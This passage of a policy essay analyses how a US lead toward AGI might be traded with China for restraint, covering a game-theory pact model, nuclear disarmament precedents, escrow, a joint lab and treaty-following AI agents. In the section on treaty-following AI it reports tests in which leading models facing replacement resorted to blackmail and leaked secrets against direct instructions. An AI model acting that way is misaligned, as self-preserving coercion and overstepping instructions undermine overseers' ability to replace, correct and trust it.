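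### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also offer a rival knowledge. In their draft paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use game theory to ask when a state that is behind would give up the race in exchange for some of the leader's discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they do not make bombs.

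Their model has two states, one ahead by a number of discoveries. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Every discovery has some economic value and a small chance of turning out to be the final breakthrough to "transformative AI", which corresponds to AGI here. Research also causes accidents that harm both states. The first state to make the breakthrough gains in every later period, and the other loses.

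Under the pact, the rival does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the rival one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader stops sharing or the rival starts research, the pact ends and both race from then on.

This deal needs no outside enforcement. The leader gives up some income, since the two states split the value of any knowledge they both have, but the leader is certain to come first and suffers fewer accidents. The rival gives up a race it would probably lose and gets a growing stock of technology for nothing. Because the rival never falls further behind, it can always go back to racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

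If the leader paid the rival in cash rather than sharing knowledge, each new discovery would leave the rival further behind. Eventually the rival would no longer be a threat, and the leader could stop paying. The rival would foresee this and return to the race shortly before that point. Expecting this, the leader would stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier payment, including the first. Stafford and Trager find that cash fails in this way when discoveries come quickly but the final breakthrough is far off. It can work when discoveries are rare, and in some cases it works where sharing knowledge does not.

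The pact also depends on how far apart the states are. In one of the paper's examples, a researching state has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each new discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Research costs 1 per period. Winning brings 1 in every later period, and losing costs 4.

| Rival's distance behind the leader | What the rival prefers | What the leader prefers | Result |
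|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery | To race | To share | Race |
| Two discoveries | To accept the pact | To share | Pact |
| Three or more | To accept the pact | To keep its discoveries | Race |

A rival one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A rival three behind would accept a pact, but the leader doesn't fear it enough to share. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the pact fails at every distance because the leader has too little to lose from a race, even though the rival would always accept. Higher stakes can therefore make a bargain easier, within limits. A rival far enough behind gives up without payment if ordinary AI discoveries are worth very little, and both states race at any distance if they are worth a great deal.

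The pact can survive some cheating. If the rival can do research in secret, it may still decide not to, because research costs money and an accident would expose the work. If the rival cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can hand over one discovery at fixed intervals instead. But after a run of bad luck, the leader might have nothing left to hand over, and the rival could not tell this from cheating.

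Nobody can convert a lead of six to eight months into the number of discoveries in the model, so the United States and China might be too close for the bargain to work, too far apart, or at the right distance. The bargain is also easiest when AGI is a long way off. In the example, AGI is ten discoveries away on average, so the rival can expect many gifts. If the next discovery were likely to be AGI, the leader would have little left to share.

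The model ends when the leader builds AGI, and neither state can act in it after that. It shows how a bargain could last until then, but not whether the leader would later keep its most important promises, which are about wealth and safety in a world with AGI.

### What keeps the leader honest

The rival's power to retaliate gives the leader a reason to keep its promise, but the rival must give up that power to accept the offer. A rival that keeps enough chips and people to start again quickly can punish a leader that stops paying, but then the leader has not got what it paid for. This is the commitment problem again. Promising a larger payment does not solve it, because a rival that is sure the leader will break its promise expects to receive nothing.

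How serious this is depends on what AGI can do. *AGI and World Government*, from the Oxford research group Forethought, describes a future in which the first project to build superintelligence quickly automates almost the whole economy and disarms every other military without bloodshed. Its owners could then decide whether to give any power back. *Sharing the AI Windfall* also accepts that a state might one day be able to break its promises with little or no consequence, and does not solve this problem. Fear of this alone might lead other states to refuse a deal, even if it was unfounded.

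If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, a rival such as China could still deter an invasion. But a threat of nuclear war over a late payment would not be credible. Cutting off rare earths would be a more proportionate response, though a leader with AGI might find substitutes and could then cut its payments a little each year.

### Five bargains over nuclear weapons

Powerful states have several times persuaded weaker ones to give up nuclear weapons or the means to make them.

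| Bargain | What the weaker side gave up | What the other side promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The right to build nuclear weapons | Civilian nuclear technology and eventual disarmament | Nearly every country joined, but the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons |
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | North Korea's production of plutonium | Two power reactors, 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and better relations | Collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
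| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | About 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine | Respect for Ukraine's borders and no use of force against it | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022 |
| Libya, 2003 | Its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and longer-range missiles | An end to sanctions and isolation | Sanctions ended, but NATO bombing helped rebels to overthrow the government in 2011 |
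| Iran deal, 2015 | Two-thirds of its centrifuges and almost all its enriched uranium | Relief from sanctions | The United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longest. At first the United States and the Soviet Union wanted only to stop the spread of weapons. Other governments, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb, refused to sign unless they got something in return. The superpowers then added articles that guaranteed access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the pact they describe, because those countries were close enough to a bomb for the superpowers to offer them a deal but not so close that they would refuse it.

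The historian Dane Swango denies that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty traded civilian nuclear help for a promise not to build weapons. He argues that the United States did not commit itself to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it was willing to help some countries that stayed outside. The effect of such help is also uncertain. Some studies find that countries that receive it are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes this less likely.

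The promise to share civilian nuclear technology has been kept better than the promise to disarm. Suppliers profit from selling the technology, and they also have a reason to keep customers satisfied, since about 40 countries have the skills and industry to make nuclear weapons. Members without the bomb have no comparable way to make the nuclear powers disarm, and China is expanding its arsenal.

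The agreement with North Korea divided the bargain into steps. North Korea froze its plutonium plants immediately but would dismantle them only as the new reactors neared completion, and it would get the most important reactor parts only after it had satisfied inspectors. The freeze lasted eight years, during which the plants could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs. But Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, which often arrived late, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002, though one was due to be finished in 2003. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment. When the United States confronted it, the oil stopped, and within months North Korea had expelled the inspectors and restarted its old reactor. It could retaliate this way because it had kept its plants, which is also why the United States had bought only a delay.

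Ukraine gave up all its power to retaliate, though it had less than the number of warheads implies, because Moscow controlled the launch codes and Ukraine would have needed time and money to take control of the weapons. Ukraine received most of the promised reactor fuel from Russia and dismantling money from the United States, because both were provided while the warheads were leaving. The last warheads left in June 1996. Russia's promise to respect the border had to last long after that, when Ukraine could no longer punish a breach, and Russia broke it. The United States and Britain had given "assurances" but had not promised to fight. They later sent weapons, which the memorandum did not require.

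The United States largely kept its promises to Libya. It lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations two years later. Nobody had promised to protect Muammar Gaddafi from a revolt, and his nuclear programme had been far from producing a bomb. NATO bombed his forces in 2011, with the Security Council's authority, after he attacked an uprising. North Korea's foreign ministry nonetheless declared that the Americans had used disarmament to prepare an invasion. A Chinese leader might draw the same lesson, because a state can keep to the terms of a deal and still attack for another reason.

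The Iran deal is the clearest warning against relying on American promises. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. European governments wanted to keep the deal, but their companies left Iran because they feared American penalties. Iran had kept thousands of centrifuges in storage, which let it retaliate by enriching uranium far beyond the deal's limits. The threat of such retaliation had not stopped Trump from leaving. A formal treaty would have given Iran only a little more protection, since American presidents have also withdrawn from ratified arms control treaties.

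Five cases are weak evidence, and each had other causes. In all five, though, the weaker side was far weaker than the United States or Russia, as China might be after the United States builds AGI. The powerful states mostly delivered what they could hand over while the other side was disarming, but were much less reliable about promises that had to last for decades.

### Making the promise believable

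One remedy is to pay in instalments. Suppose that after a rival stops work, its chance of winning falls by 0.05 a year, from 0.2 to zero over four years. The value of returning to the race then falls by 4 a year, from 16 to zero, so four yearly payments of 4 would make up for the loss. If the leader pays at the start of each year, the rival can take the money and keep building in secret. If the leader pays at the end, it can withhold the last payment, because by then the rival has no chance of winning. A rival that expects this will restart a year earlier, and the bargain unravels as it does in Stafford and Trager's model.

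Smaller, more frequent payments would at least limit what either side could lose at once. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests starting with steps both sides can reverse, so China might pause its project instead of dismantling it. But each instalment gives legislators another chance to refuse to fund it, as with the oil promised to North Korea.

A third party could hold the money so that the leader cannot withhold the last payment. In January 1981, the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England under the control of Algeria's central bank. The Bank of England released the funds when Algeria confirmed that 52 American hostages had left Iran, so neither government had to trust the other. A similar arrangement worked less well in 2023, when the United States let $6 billion of Iranian oil money move to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange.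 After Hamas attacked Israel that October, Washington and Qatar agreed to keep Iran from using the money. Qatar hosts a large American air base and would have found it hard to refuse Washington.

The holder must therefore be able to resist the leader even after the leader has AGI. It might help to put the assets where countries friendly to the rival could seize them. Bostrom suggests spreading the AGI company's data centres across several countries, which could take them over if the United States broke its promise, or fitting chips with a lock that several parties could jointly use to disable them. The threat would work only while the leader needed those data centres, and the leader could avoid it by building more at home.

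A joint laboratory would let the United States and China have AGI at the same time. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the merged laboratory so that it stayed ahead of every other. It would train one basic model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Each country would also get roughly half of the compute for running the models, because an equally capable model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

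A joint laboratory deals with the commitment problem better than any payment could, because China would already have the model if the partnership ended. But it is full power-sharing, so the leader would give up its lead. If American laboratories' sixteenfold advantage in compute also applied to the chips that run models, the United States would have to hand over nearly half of those chips to make the two countries equal. Either country could also take the joint model home and improve it in secret. Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint laboratory remaining the best in the world, but a secret project that started from its latest model would not need long to overtake it.

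The International Space Station is a modest precedent. Its Russian part depends on American electricity, the station depends on Russian engines to stay in orbit, and the two countries have kept working together there despite the war in Ukraine. A laboratory might similarly divide essential equipment between two countries, though software is much easier to copy than a space station. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours a different international project, partly because it would require fewer concessions to authoritarian countries than one led by the UN. But it would be less likely to include China, and China's absence could lead to a race or a conflict.

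The leader might also build its promise to share benefits into its AI. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out their government's instructions unless these would break a particular treaty. If the treaty required the United States to send China a share of its AI income, agents running the payment system would refuse an order to stop the payments. The article suggests that this could make such promises almost irrevocable, if the technical and legal problems can be solved. The design could also keep agents from breaking a treaty on their own initiative to help their government. Other states would find it hard to tell such a breach from deliberate cheating by the government.

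An agent can bind a government only while the government keeps using it. Officials could retrain the agent, replace it or send orders through people instead. China would therefore have to check which systems were running on important American computers, and the United States would be reluctant to allow that. The promise would be stronger if the government depended too heavily on its agents to replace them quickly. But then elected leaders could not easily change a treaty that was going wrong.

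Developers would also have to make agents that obey a treaty. The article notes that in tests, leading models facing replacement have resorted to blackmail and leaked secrets, often against direct instructions. A treaty is harder to follow than an instruction because governments disagree about what treaties mean. After the break-ins of 2026, few governments would trust an American agent to obey one. A narrower rule, such as a ban on attacking another member's computer networks, would be easier to test than a general duty to share the gains from AGI.

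### Paying one rival may attract others

If the leader paid one country to stop, others might start projects in order to be paid. Suppose a government could put together a plausible AGI project at a cost of 5 and saw a one-in-four chance of receiving the same 30 that the leader gave its first rival. The average payment would be 7.5, which is more than the project would cost, so the government would have reason to start one even if it did not want AGI. Stafford and Trager leave this out because their model has only two states.

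The cost of a real AGI project would deter most countries, since the largest data centres cost billions of dollars, but a government would only need to look like a threat to be bought off. It could start from one of the published Chinese models, rent chips and hire some well-known researchers, and the leading state might struggle to tell a serious attempt from a bluff.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits this problem in two ways. It recognises only states that tested a bomb before 1 January 1967 as nuclear powers, so a later test does not earn that status. It also offers civilian nuclear technology to every member, so no country needs to start a weapons programme to qualify. An AGI agreement could offer basic benefits to all its members on the same terms. China would still want far more than the other members because it would be giving up far more, and governments with smaller projects would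 ask for a larger share too.

The leader could refuse to pay anyone who started an AGI project after a fixed date, and China might help enforce that cutoff. Once China had given up its own project, it would not want India or Russia to take its place. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War for much the same reason.
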